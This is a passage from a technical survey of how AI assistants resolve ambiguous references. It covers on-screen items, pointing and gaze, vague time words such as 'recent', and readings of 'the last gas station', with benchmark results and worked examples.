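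The *query rewriter* works in parallel. It handles follow-ups such as "What about United States?" after a question about France's currency, and corrections such as "I meant Austria" after the assistant has answered about Australia. Later components receive both the rewrite and the user's original words, so they can ignore a bad rewrite.

Ates and colleagues designed the whole system to run on a phone so that the contents of the user's screen would not have to leave the device. The rewriter has 4.5 million parameters, the detector 116,000 and the resolver 196,000, which is very small even for 2023. The detector and resolver together found exactly the right items for 81 percent of requests about the screen and 92 percent of requests about lists in a conversation. The rewriter matched the expected wording for 88 percent of follow-ups with pronouns or missing words and for 71 percent of corrections.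 These last two figures may slightly understate its accuracy, because a rewrite can be right without matching word for word.

A year later, a team at Apple that included several of the same researchers replaced the detector and resolver with a language model. *ReALM* (Moniz, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) treats reference resolution as a multiple-choice question. The model takes the request and a numbered list of items, and outputs the numbers of the items the user means, or 0 for none. Pharmacies listed in the conversation are easy to present this way because each entry already has a name and an address. Items on a screen are harder to present because a text model can't detect where they are.

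ReALM therefore turns the screen into text that roughly keeps its layout. Other software on the phone first finds the items a user might act on, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and reports their positions along with the text around them. ReALM sorts these items and the surrounding text by the centres of their boxes, from top to bottom and from left to right. It puts everything at about the same height on one line, separated by tabs, and marks the items the user could be referring to with numbers and double braces.

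In one of the paper's examples, the resulting text contains "9 AM – 5 PM" as item 1, a phone number as item 2, "5 PM – 9 PM" as item 3 and another phone number as item 4. The user says "Call the evening number," and the model outputs 4. It has to match "evening" with the second set of hours, then match those hours with the number next to them. The resolver in MARRS scored each item separately, so it had no good way to connect the hours to the number.

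Moniz and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google, and compared them with a retrained copy of MARRS and with GPT-4 as of January 2024. A model's answer to a request counted as correct only if it included all the right items and no others.

| Correct (%) | Screen | Conversation | Template requests | Alarms, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARRS | 83.5 | 92.1 | 99.4 | 84.5 |
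| GPT-4 | 90.1 | 97.0 | 58.7 | 98.4 |
| ReALM, 80 million parameters | 88.9 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| ReALM, 3 billion parameters | 93.0 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 97.8 |

GPT-4 received screenshots for the screen requests, so ReALM's plain-text layout evidently kept most of the relevant information. The template column is a weaker measure of understanding. For "Can you make it brighter?", the expected answer included both a phone setting and a device in the home. GPT-4 chose only the setting, which counted as wrong, though many people would have done the same. ReALM had trained on Apple's data and could learn such conventions, while GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt.

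The test used web pages with phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses, which suit this method well, but the grid that follows "show me recent photos" contains almost no text. ReALM does not cover images or buttons, and a tab between two items doesn't record how far apart they are or which is bigger. To resolve "the one with the red car", an assistant needs either descriptions of the photos from another program or a model that can process images. The same is true of products now on sale that offer screen awareness.

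Written descriptions of objects can work well where they exist. In *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems*, Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) gave language models the dialogue and detailed data about each object in a scene, but no images, and had them reason step by step about which object the user meant. With a few examples, the models handled unfamiliar scenarios and objects better than earlier systems trained on labelled dialogues. A shop can take such data from its catalogue, but an assistant in a user's kitchen usually has no equivalent source.

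### In the physical scene

When an assistant works from a camera image, a question often fits several things in it. In *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025) collected 5,500 questions about images and marked every region each question could refer to. The ambiguous questions had a median of three possible regions. In 62 percent of a sample of 265 of these, the ambiguity came from several things of the same kind, as when someone asks "What is next to the mirror?" and there are two mirrors. In another 31 percent, the candidates were of different kinds, typically because the question was as vague as "What is this?"

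Vague questions made up 89 percent of the ambiguous questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. A wrong guess can harm someone who can't check it. In one example, a user asks "What is the cleaning product?" when both window cleaner and dish soap are in view.

Chen and colleagues found only 165 such questions among the 4,440 they searched in existing collections, or just under 4 percent. That figure probably understates the problem for smart glasses, because the people who asked those questions had no reason to expect anyone to see them point, so they needed to choose their words more carefully than people who can point.

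A gesture adds one more factor to the formula for choosing a reading:

P(object | words, gesture) ∝ P(words | object) × P(gesture | object) × P(object)

P(gesture | object) is the probability that a user who meant this object would make the observed gesture. The formula assumes that, for a given object, the wording and the gesture don't affect each other, which is a simplification because people who point use vaguer words. Suppose a user in a shop points at a rail with a white jacket and a brown one and asks "How much is that jacket?" The words fit both jackets equally well, and neither is more likely beforehand. If a user who meant the white jacket would be four times as likely to point in that direction as one who meant the brown jacket, the probability that the user means the white jacket is 80 percent.

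A system can estimate that factor by extending a line from the finger and checking which objects lie near it. If the estimated direction is off by 5 degrees, the line misses its target by about 9 centimetres at one metre and 26 centimetres at three, which is enough to land on the next jacket. The system also has to judge depth, because an object can appear beside the fingertip in a flat image even when the line passes well in front of it or behind it.

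Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tested how well models that take both images and text identify what a person is pointing at. Their benchmark, EgoPoint-Bench, has 10,567 questions about simulated scenes and 1,162 about real ones. For the simulated scenes, they placed a virtual camera at eye height, turned a virtual hand until its index finger lined up with the target, and discarded scenes where something blocked the line between finger and target. For the real ones, eight volunteers wearing smart glasses pointed at things in homes, shops, streets and zoos and named each one aloud, which gave the researchers the correct referent. The questions range from explicit ("the object I am pointing at") to bare ("this"), and some contain a false assumption that the model should reject.

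| Score (%) | Simulated | Real | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 72 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 55 | 67 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 81 | 72 | 78 |
| Random choice | 31 | 29 | 30 |

Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B by hand. In the most common errors, the model described something right next to the finger, or ignored the hand and described whatever stood out in the scene. In one case, the user pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one in the image, and both models answered about that one. In the formula, these models replace P(gesture | object) with nearness in the picture, or leave it out and rely on P(object).

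These habits probably come from training. Most photos on the internet show their subject large and near the middle, and few show the photographer's own hand pointing at it, so a guess based on prominence is usually right. In the simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent when the question mentioned pointing and 60 percent when it just used "this", which also hints that the models weren't following the finger.

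Fine-tuning on simulated scenes raised the overall scores of the open models by 15 to 25 points, but the gains were smaller on real footage. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 23 points on simulated scenes and 14 on real ones, where it matched Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been fine-tuned. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B gained 24 points on simulated scenes and 8 on real ones. Real people point less precisely than simulated hands, which software aligns with the target, and real arms and surroundings vary more.

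A still image also doesn't show how the hand moves. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPointVQA, a benchmark built from short videos. Its test set has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 clips that people recorded with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. The questions cover six tasks, such as naming the object the user points at, counting others like it, or giving the order in which the user pointed at several things. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68 percent, GPT-5 63 percent and GPT-4o 47 percent, compared with 26 percent for guessing. GPT-5 named the object correctly 76 percent of the time but scored only 54 percent on questions about several gestures in sequence.

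The movement in a gesture seems to carry information. When Choi and colleagues replaced the 32 evenly spaced video frames with the single clearest frame of each gesture, the open model InternVL3-8B named the object correctly 61 percent of the time, down from 66 percent. One frame may not show whether a hand is pointing or just passing through the view.

They also tried giving the model the hand's position directly. A separate program estimates the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame. A small network condenses these 63 coordinates into one token, which goes into the model's input beside that frame's image. If the program's confidence that it has found a hand is too low, no token is added for that frame.

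Fine-tuning InternVL3-8B on about 18,000 questions without the hand tokens raised its accuracy at naming the object only from 66 to 69 percent. With the tokens, it reached 75 percent. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip onto the video gave 70 percent, and writing the coordinates as text gave no more than 69. The tokens added about a quarter of a second to a response that took 2.6 seconds. Even with the hand's exact pose, the largest version of the model averaged only 68 percent over all six tasks.

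Neither benchmark shows how often a model finds the right object without using the gesture. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a third dataset, EgoPoint-Ground, which contains 15,338 images of pointing hands. About 39 percent are real captures, and the rest were composed, generated or edited by software. The model has to draw a box around the target, and is normally given a short phrase such as "that boy" and the location of the hand in the image. Qwen3-VL-4B drew an acceptable box 70 percent of the time with both, 68 percent with only the phrase, 61 percent with only the hand's location, and 57 percent with neither.

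The model found the right object in more than half of the images without being told anything about it. It may have used the gesture, since the hand was still visible, or it may have picked the most obvious thing in view, which is often the target. Nearly half of the targets are people. Either way, a score of 70 percent on this dataset is less impressive than it looks. Human participants scored about 91 percent.

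EgoPoint-Ground also shows that better instructions help. One prompt made Qwen3-VL work in stages: judge the direction of the hand, follow an imaginary line from it, list the objects on that line, and check which one fits the words. With no further training, this raised the share of acceptable boxes on real images to 82 percent, compared with 70 percent for the best result without the prompt. The models evidently already had some ability to follow a pointing finger but did not use it by default.

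### Where the user is looking

People nearly always look at what they are asking about, even when they don't point. *IRIS* (Madinei, Karmakar et al., 2026) used gaze to resolve ambiguous questions. Ten participants looked at 50 photos on a monitor and asked a question aloud about each. They kept their heads on a chin rest while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. For 40 of the photos, they had to ask a question that fitted more than one object, such as the colour of a mug when there were two. Afterwards they clicked on the object they had meant.

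The system keeps only the fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) that fall within one second of the start of speech. It drops any that are more than 2 degrees (about 2 centimetres on that monitor) from their median position. It marks the rest as white crosses on a copy of the photo, then sends the original, the marked copy and the transcribed question to the model, which needs no special training.

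On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 35 percent without gaze to 77 percent with it. On clear questions, it rose from 83 to 86 percent, which could be chance. The 35 percent baseline may be a little unfair, since the prompt asked for a short answer about a specific object, which discouraged the model from asking which one the user meant.

In a comparison of ten models, apparently graded automatically, the baseline scores without gaze were higher, at 50 to 59 percent, but adding gaze still raised the scores of nine models by at least 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 59 to 82 percent and GPT-5 from 54 to 77. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained only 2.5 points, so a model also has to be capable enough to use the crosses.

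Gaze was most informative from about 0.2 seconds before the participant began to speak until 0.4 seconds after. Before that, people were still looking around, and afterward their eyes had begun to move on. An assistant therefore has to record gaze before the user starts to speak. Choosing fixations by time and position raised accuracy by 17.7 percent compared with giving the model all of them.

Gaze also failed in ways that a better model couldn't fix. In 12 percent of the trials with gaze, the model answered correctly when given the participant's click but not when given the fixations. One participant's gaze fell between two doors. Even at the best moment, the typical distance between gaze and click was about 3.5 degrees. On a phone held 30 centimetres away, that is almost 2 centimetres, roughly the width of one thumbnail in a four-column photo grid. An assistant can probably use gaze to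 identify which part of the grid a user means by "that one", but often not which photo. The eye trackers in consumer devices may also be less accurate than the one in the laboratory.

### What to capture and what still goes wrong

| Place | What the assistant must capture | What still fails afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Earlier requests and answers, and who made them | Finding the relevant exchange, and noticing that a request depends on one |
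| Screen | Each item's type, text and position, or an image of the screen | Referring to pictures and fine details of layout, if the assistant has only text |
| Physical scene | The view, the hand or gaze, and the timing of both relative to the words | Following the hand or gaze to the right object when another is closer or more prominent |

Conversation is the easiest context to capture, since the assistant takes part in it, although remembering a household's requests for months reduces the household's privacy. A phone also has an exact record of what it is displaying, so most failures with on-screen references happen because one program doesn't pass information to another. The physical scene is the hardest context to capture and to interpret. Capturing it requires a camera that is already on, and in a moving car, the object may be out of view before the user finishes the question. Models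 from late 2025 still made mistakes that people rarely make, even when the picture showed both the hand and the target.

Many references draw on two of these places at once. In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) recorded 6.7 hours of conversation in which one person showed another around a virtual apartment. Pronouns and phrases like "that one" made up about half of the main speaker's 4,211 references to objects and more than two thirds of the partner's. When a speaker names a sofa and calls it "it" ten seconds later, the listener learns from the conversation that "it" is a sofa and sees in the scene where the sofa is.

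Deichler and colleagues first used the conversation to rewrite the reference as an explicit description, then gave that description to a model that locates objects in an image. This improved results by 11 to 22 points on average. For pronouns, GroundingDINO, a detector that works best with short descriptions, found the right object 57 percent of the time after rewriting. That was nearly double the best result from a model that had to interpret the conversation and search the image in one step, but the detector still failed on more than four in ten pronouns. The models in the comparison are fairly old, and a current one may manage both steps by itself.

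## Interpreting "recent" and other time words

"Show me recent photos" is underspecified even though it has no pronoun or pointing word to resolve. An assistant needs a start date to run the search, and "recent" doesn't supply one. Other time words supply a date, or nearly do.

### Three kinds of time expression

An explicit date such as "25 December 2023" means the same day no matter who says it or when. A relative expression such as "yesterday" or "last month" is measured from the time of speech, and it gives an exact range once the listener knows that time. A vague expression such as "recently", "just" or "a while ago" is also measured from the time of speech, but it has no exact range even when the listener knows that time. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller et al., 2025) tests language models on all three kinds of expression.

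Some time expressions depend on a fact that the words don't supply. The date of "Christmas 2023" is general knowledge, but "Tom's birthday" requires personal knowledge, which an assistant may find in the user's contacts or calendar. Once the dates are known, both expressions are as easy to handle as explicit dates.

### Counting from the speech time

Converting a relative time expression to a date is mostly calendar arithmetic, but the assistant still has to make some choices even when it knows today's date. Suppose a user speaks at 8 p.m. on Saturday 5 December 2026.

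| Expression | Date range | Remaining choice |
|---|---|---|
| "yesterday" | 4 December | Which time zone to use for photos taken abroad |
| "last week" | 23–29 November | Whether weeks start on Monday; with a Sunday start, 22–28 November |
| "last month" | 1–30 November | Whether the user means the calendar month or the past 30 days |
| "the past week" | 28 November to 5 December | Whether to start at 8 p.m. or at midnight |

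Interpreting "today" strictly by the calendar date can also give the wrong result. A party guest who asks for "today's photos" at half past midnight almost certainly wants photos from the whole evening, not just the last thirty minutes.

Programs have done this conversion for decades. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution* (Wiebe, O'Hara and colleagues, 1997) described one that followed Spanish conversations between people arranging a meeting. It stored each time as a start and an end, with slots for the month, date, weekday, hour and part of the day. It resolved "tomorrow" and "last week" from the date of the conversation. When someone said "How about Wednesday at 2?" on Monday 19 August, it chose the next Wednesday and filled in 2 p.m. on 21 August.

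The program could also count from a time that someone had already mentioned. If one person proposes Wednesday 2 August and the other replies "No, how about Friday at 2?", the reply means Friday 4 August, whatever today's date is. The program kept a list of all the times mentioned so far and scored the possible interpretations by how recently someone had mentioned the earlier time, how common that type of link was and how plausible the result was. This also helped with unclear phrases such as "doce a dos", which can mean "twelve to two", "the twelfth to the second" or "the twelfth at two". The first is most likely if the conversation has already reached noon on a particular day.

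Interpreting "Wednesday" as the next Wednesday works for planning a meeting, but not for finding existing photos. Wiebe and colleagues noted that verb tense can show whether to count forward or backward, but they left it out because the tenses in their dialogues hardly varied. An assistant that searches both a calendar and a photo library needs tense to tell whether the user means a past Wednesday, as in "What did I do on Wednesday?", or a coming one, as in "What am I doing on Wednesday?"

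"Last" can be ambiguous when it comes before a day or month. On a Thursday, "last Tuesday" could mean two days ago or nine. *See you next Tuesday*, an essay from Lund University, tested "next" and "last" with days and months at various distances from an imagined moment of speaking. Participants found the phrases most ambiguous when the day or month was a medium distance away. An assistant could therefore reasonably treat "last Tuesday" as clear on some days of the week and doubtful on others.

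### When the model does not have the date

A language model has no clock, so developers usually put the date in the prompt. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins its search agent's instructions with today's date. When Cai and colleagues measured which dates the agent searched for, they left out phrases such as "past week" because search engines don't resolve them to concrete dates. The model has to convert such phrases to dates before it searches.

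Without a date in the prompt, the model infers the current date from its training data. If that data ends in 2024, the model may turn "photos from last month" into a search for a month in 2024. It counts back one month correctly but from the wrong date, so the user sees an empty grid or photos that are two years old.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) examined this fallback in two ways. The first was to ask the model for the year. The second was to give it sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms.

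In 13 models trained only on general text, the first stage of training, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. These models were much less accurate when asked to state the year. Answers from the small open model OLMo2-1B had a standard deviation of 15 years across ten wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, its answer was always 2023, the most common year in those examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples and repeated the fine-tuning, its answer was 2223.

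They then put a different current year in the prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such prompts in training stated the given year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. The newer Qwen3.5-9B stated the year correctly every time, but its tenses matched 1 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for tense, at 53 percent. Editing the model's weights didn't solve the problem either. Edits aimed at tense brought the year its tenses implied to within six years of the target, but the stated year stayed at about 2023.

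For photo search, the stated year probably matters more, because the model uses it to calculate dates. Most of the years tested were also far from any an assistant will encounter, since people usually use an assistant only a year or two after its training data ends. OLMo2-1B's tenses did match when the prompt gave the year as 2029. The study measured single words in open-weight models, not date calculations, so it doesn't show how often assistants misinterpret "last month". It does give developers a reason to calculate dates in ordinary code instead of relying on whatever date the model treats as the present.

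### How long "recently" lasts

The time span that "recently" covers depends on the event, so knowing the current time isn't enough to interpret it. "John has just smoked a cigarette" suggests minutes, while "John has just married" may suggest weeks. In two experiments reported in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) asked people to estimate such intervals in numbers. The estimates were longer for things people do rarely and for things that take a long time.

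Forty years later, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) turned this pattern into a formula in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*. They used data from a survey they had published in 2024. Native English speakers read how long ago something had happened and rated how well a sentence described it, such as "Tom had his birthday recently" one day after his birthday. The survey covered six events, four adverbials ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago") and seven lengths of time for each event. With 100 people per event, this produced 16,800 ratings, which the researchers rescaled from 0 to 1.

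The model is "factorized" because it gives each adverbial one fixed meaning and each event one timescale, then combines them:

fit(adverbial, event, t) = P_Adv(P_Ev(t))

P_Ev(t) = ½ × [1 + erf(t / (σ_e × √2))]

P_Adv(x) = exp(−½ × [(x − μ_a) / σ_a]²)

Here t is the time since the event. The first step, P_Ev, converts t to a position on a common scale using erf, a function derived from the bell curve. The position starts at 0.5 when the event has just happened and rises towards 1 as the event recedes into the past. The event's timescale, σ_e, sets how slowly it rises. The second step, P_Adv, gives how well the adverbial fits an event at that position. It is a bell-shaped curve centred at μ_a, with its width set by σ_a.

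The fitted centre is 0.45 for "recently" and 0.48 for "just", with widths of 0.09 and 0.04. Both centres are below 0.5, so both words fit best immediately after the event, but the fit of "just" declines faster as time passes. The centre is 0.78 for "some time ago" and 1.00 for "long time ago".

The fitted timescales run from 935 minutes for brushing teeth to about four and a half years for a marriage. Solving the formula for the time at which the fit equals 0.5 gives approximate limits for each word:

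| Event | "Just" falls to 0.5 after | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after | "Long time ago" rises to 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Birthday | 15 days | 31 days | 4 months |
| Vacation | 19 days | 39 days | 5½ months |
| Year abroad | 59 days | 121 days | 17 months |
| Marriage | 110 days | 228 days | 2.7 years |

Suppose a user got a haircut and returned from a trip abroad on the same day three weeks ago. The vacation timescale, about 275 days, can apply to the trip. The survey didn't include haircuts, so their timescale has to be assumed. A haircut is short and happens every month or two, which puts its timescale between those of brushing teeth and a birthday, say 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days.

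For the haircut, t / σ_e is 21 / 69, or about 0.30. P_Ev converts this to 0.62, and the curve for "recently" gives a fit of 0.17. For the trip, 21 / 275 is about 0.08, P_Ev gives 0.53, and the fit is 0.67. Most people would therefore accept "my recent trip" but hesitate at "my recent haircut". With these values, even a trip that ended 30 days ago fits "recently" better (0.58) than a haircut from 10 days ago (0.49). Doubling the assumed timescale for haircuts would double the period during which a haircut counts as recent, from about 10 days to 20.

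The factorized model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.20 on average. A model with a separate curve for each combination of event and adverbial had the same average error, but it needed 24 curves, while the factorized model needs ten functions, one for each event and one for each adverbial. Some of the error is unavoidable because people disagree, and a single curve can't match all their ratings. The error was largest for "some time ago", at 0.28, compared with 0.18 for "recently".

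This is good evidence that one meaning per word is enough for these six events. The evidence is weaker for new events, because Kenneweg and colleagues fitted and scored the model on the same ratings, and each new event needs a timescale that currently has to come from another survey. The model also requires "recently" to last about twice as long as "just" for every event, and six events are too few to test this very thoroughly.

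The curve is also hard to use for choosing a cut-off because it shows only average ratings. An average of 0.5 may mean that half the people fully accept "recently" and half reject it, or that everyone finds it so-so. In the first case, any cut-off disappoints many users. In the second, an assistant can include the borderline photos or leave them out, and few people will mind.

### How models score on each kind

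TRAVELER tests whether language models can interpret explicit dates, relative time expressions and vague ones. Each type accounts for one third of its 3,300 questions, which are about invented household events. Each prompt gives the current date and time, a list of 5 to 100 dated events, and a question such as "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen yesterday?" Other questions ask who did something, how often, or when someone last did it.

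Explicit and relative questions have a definite answer. For the vague ones, the researchers ran seven new surveys, one for each type of event, with 50 native speakers in each. The median rating p serves as the probability that an adverbial fits an event of a given age. If several events in the list match the question, the answer "yes" earns the probability that the adverbial fits at least one of them:

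score("yes") = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago, and the question is whether he did so "a long time ago". The survey gives 0 for the first meal and 0.75 for the second. "Yes" therefore scores 0.75 and "no" scores 0.25. (A week is a long time for risotto, while a vacation takes more than five months to get there.)

| Correct (%) | Explicit | Relative | Vague |
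|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 84 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama3-8B | 75 | 58 | 45 |
| Llama3-70B | 92 | 74 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 64 | 42 |
| Average | 84 | 58 | 39 |

These models are from early 2024, so the scores are outdated. The drop from explicit to relative questions is still informative because every prompt contained the current date, so the models had the context they needed but failed to use it correctly. Longer lists made this worse, and GPT-4's score on relative questions fell by 39 points between 5 and 100 events. An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by passing a start date and an end date to a search index, which compares the dates itself.

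The scores on vague questions understate how well the models did. In the risotto example, even the best answer earns only 0.75, so a perfect model would score below 100 percent. The researchers also chose their prompt using only its results on the explicit and relative questions. Llama3-8B beat the much larger Llama3-70B on vague questions, which is another reason not to treat those scores as a simple measure of ability.

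When a user asks for a fact, an assistant also has to judge whether a stored answer is still correct. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) presents RecencyQA, 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. For 1,121 of them, the class depends on the situation. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them.

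With a few examples in its prompt, Gemma 3 27B, the best of six open models, chose the right class 52 percent of the time and was right or one class off 79 percent of the time. A language model produced the labels, which matched the majority of human annotators on 76 percent of a 240-question sample, so some answers counted as errors may be correct and the labels wrong.

A harder test gave Gemma the same question in two situations that called for different classes. It was right 47 percent of the time in the first situation and 45 percent in the second, but right in both only 15 percent of the time. If the answers had been independent, both would have been right about 21 percent of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model tends to repeat its answer to a question without adjusting it enough to the situation.

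The same kind of adjustment matters for photos, although RecencyQA doesn't measure how old a "recent" event can be. A user may add photos every few minutes at a wedding and then none for a month. A list of recent photos that the assistant compiled before the ceremony is out of date by the evening, and a time window that suits an ordinary month may be far too wide on the wedding day.

### Four policies for "show me recent photos"

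An assistant can interpret "recent" as a fixed window, such as the past seven days, or as the newest N photos, whatever their dates. It can also scale the window to the kind of event, as the factorized model does, or sort the whole library by date and let the user decide where to stop.

Suppose the user speaks at 8 p.m. on Saturday 5 December. Their photo library has 12 screenshots from this week, 400 photos of a wedding that ran from noon to midnight on Saturday 28 November, and 90 photos from a trip abroad that ended on 8 November. Everything else is from the summer or earlier.

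| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Past seven days, counted to the hour | The screenshots and the wedding party after 8 p.m., without the ceremony |
| Newest 50 | The screenshots and the last 38 photos of the wedding |
| Window scaled to a vacation, 39 days | The screenshots, the whole wedding and the trip |
| Sorted by date, no cut-off | The same photos as the scaled window, followed by the summer and everything before it |

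Rounding to whole days would bring back the ceremony photos, but a fixed window doesn't suit both occasional and frequent photographers. Someone who takes photos twice a year will usually get an empty grid, even though their most recent photos are easy to identify. A window long enough to help them would give a daily photographer hundreds of pictures to look through.

Showing the newest N photos always fills the grid, which suits people who take photos only occasionally. It fails when one burst takes every place, as when fifty nearly identical shots of a dog from this morning push out yesterday's graduation. N also isn't tied to a period of time, so the same request may cover ten minutes for one user and three years for another.

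A scaled window works best when the user names an event, because "photos of my recent haircut" and "photos from my recent trip" can then have different limits. "Recent photos" names no event, so the assistant needs another source for the timescale. The user's own habits are a sensible one, since people allow longer intervals for things that happen rarely. But a user may take different kinds of photos at very different rates. Someone who photographs receipts every day for work and their family twice a year would get a window of a few days, which would be full of receipts and leave out the last holiday.

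Sorting by date avoids all of these errors because it never excludes the photo the user wants. For a single kind of event, it also gives the same order as the factorized model, in which "recently" fits less and less well as time passes. But sorting isn't enough when the request needs a definite set. The assistant can't use the whole library to answer "Send my recent photos to Tom" or to calculate the percentage of people wearing hats in recent photos. Sorting also doesn't help a user who is driving and can't look at the screen to scroll through the photos and decide where to stop.

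Some memory systems, which store past conversations so that an assistant can search them later, also avoid a cut-off. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) publish the instructions for their system in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*. When the system stores a conversation, it must use the session date to convert relative dates such as "yesterday" and "next Monday" into calendar dates. When it plans a search, it may filter by date only if the question or the recent conversation contains a concrete date or an unambiguous range. For "recently", "earlier" and even "last week", it should usually set no filter and rely on the dates attached to the results.

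Leaving out the filter for "recently" is cautious, because a filter that is too narrow would remove the right memory before it reaches the model that writes the answer. Without a filter, there are only more memories to sort through. The rule is harder to justify for "last week", which has a fairly exact range. It probably exists because the planning step receives the user's question and the recent turns of the conversation, but today's date isn't among its listed inputs. If so, adding one line with the date to the prompt would let the system use this filter.

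LycheeMemory's instructions also tell the model not to confuse when someone mentioned an event with when it happened. Photo libraries can cause the same confusion. A scan of a 1985 print may carry the date of the scan, and a friend's pictures from last summer may carry the date the user saved them. Any of the four policies would then show these old photos as recent, which is a mistake unless the user means recently added photos, as some will.

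For "show me recent photos", sorting by date is the safest choice, because the user can stop scrolling when the photos get too old. To send, delete or count recent photos, the assistant needs a cut-off. A window scaled to the event or the user's habits is a better starting point than a fixed number of days, but the assistant should state the dates it used, because the user can't infer them from a message that has already been sent.

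## Interpreting "the last gas station"

An assistant can answer "show me recent photos" with many photos, but it must answer "Where was the last gas station?" with one place, and the wrong place may be an hour's drive from the right one. To choose the right one, it needs three things the speaker leaves out: a set of candidates, an order for them, and a limit beyond which candidates don't count.

### A set, an order and a limit

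With those three things, "last" is easy to define:

last(C, ≤, L) = max {x ∈ C : x ≤ L}

C is the set of candidates, ≤ is the order and L is the limit. The part in braces keeps the candidates that don't pass the limit, and max picks the one furthest along in the order. If no candidates are left, the phrase has no referent. This happens, for example, when someone asks about the last station the car passed and it hasn't passed any yet.

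This formula treats "last" as a superlative, like "highest". Linguists have also described it as an ordinal, like "second". In *First and last as superlatives of before and after*, Alstott (2025) argues that "last" is the superlative of "after", so the last station is the one that comes after all the others. Part of the evidence is that "the last stations before the border" can be three stations in three different places, while "the second stations before the border" sounds odd.

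If this analysis is right, "most recent" and "final" don't have to be separate meanings of "last". The last station is the most recent one if the limit is the car's present position, and the final one if the limit is the end of the road. The query is still ambiguous because these readings refer to different stations, but one rule can compute each of them.

The situation often determines which order "last" refers to. In *Ordinal numbers* (Alstott, 2023), "the fourth train" can mean the fourth earliest train or, when someone is counting a row of trains, the fourth from the left. Gas stations can be ordered by their position along the route, by when the car visited them, or by when someone mentioned them.

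Limiting the set of candidates is called domain restriction, and speakers often leave the limit unstated. *Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She gave me the most expensive present." The comparison may cover all the presents in the world, those the speaker received for a birthday, or those she gave that day. Similarly, "the last gas station" may mean the last of all the stations on the road or the last one where the driver stopped.

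Pyatkin and colleagues labelled 3,146 superlatives in encyclopedia articles, product reviews, news, novels and dialogues. About 42 percent of them, and 56 percent of those in the dialogues, left part of the comparison unsaid. Given single sentences, GPT-4 described the comparison set correctly 78 percent of the time, but for superlatives with an unsaid part it managed only 63 percent, even with the whole paragraph. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the dataset includes only words that a grammar tagger marked as superlatives, which probably excludes "last".

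### Six stations and six readings

Suppose a car is at km 120 of a 300 km route. There are gas stations at km 40, 95, 110, 180, 240 and 290, and the car refuelled at km 40. A desert begins at km 200, and the remaining fuel will last another 140 km. The driver has just asked which station so far had the cheapest fuel, and the assistant named the one at km 95. Each station is the right answer under a different reading of "the last gas station".

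| Reading | Candidates | Order | Limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last passed | All stations on the route | Along the route | The car, km 120 | km 110 |
| Last used | Stations where the car refuelled | In time | Now | km 40 |
| Last before the desert | All stations on the route | Along the route | The desert's edge, km 200 | km 180 |
| Last within range | All stations on the route | Along the route | The end of the fuel, km 260 | km 240 |
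| Last before the destination | All stations on the route | Along the route | The destination, km 300 | km 290 |
| Last mentioned | Stations named in the conversation | Order of mention | Now | km 95 |

The readings also need different data, and different cues make each of them more likely.

| Reading | Data needed | Cues that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Last passed | Position, route, station map | "Was"; a remark about something by the road |
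| Last used | Trip history | "Was"; a lost wallet or a missing receipt |
| Last before the desert | Route, station map, the desert's edge | "Is"; a preceding question about the desert |
| Last within range | Position, route, station map, fuel level | "Is"; a low tank |
| Last before the destination | Route, station map, destination | "Is"; a plan to return a hire car with a full tank |
| Last mentioned | Dialogue | A preceding answer that named a station |

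The assistant can identify the last station passed from the current position and the planned route as long as the car keeps moving forward. Suppose the driver turns around at km 120 and is now back at km 100. The formula follows the order of the original route, so it gives the station at km 95, which the car hasn't reached yet on the way back. The station the car passed most recently is the one at km 110, but the assistant can only work this out if it has a record of the trip.

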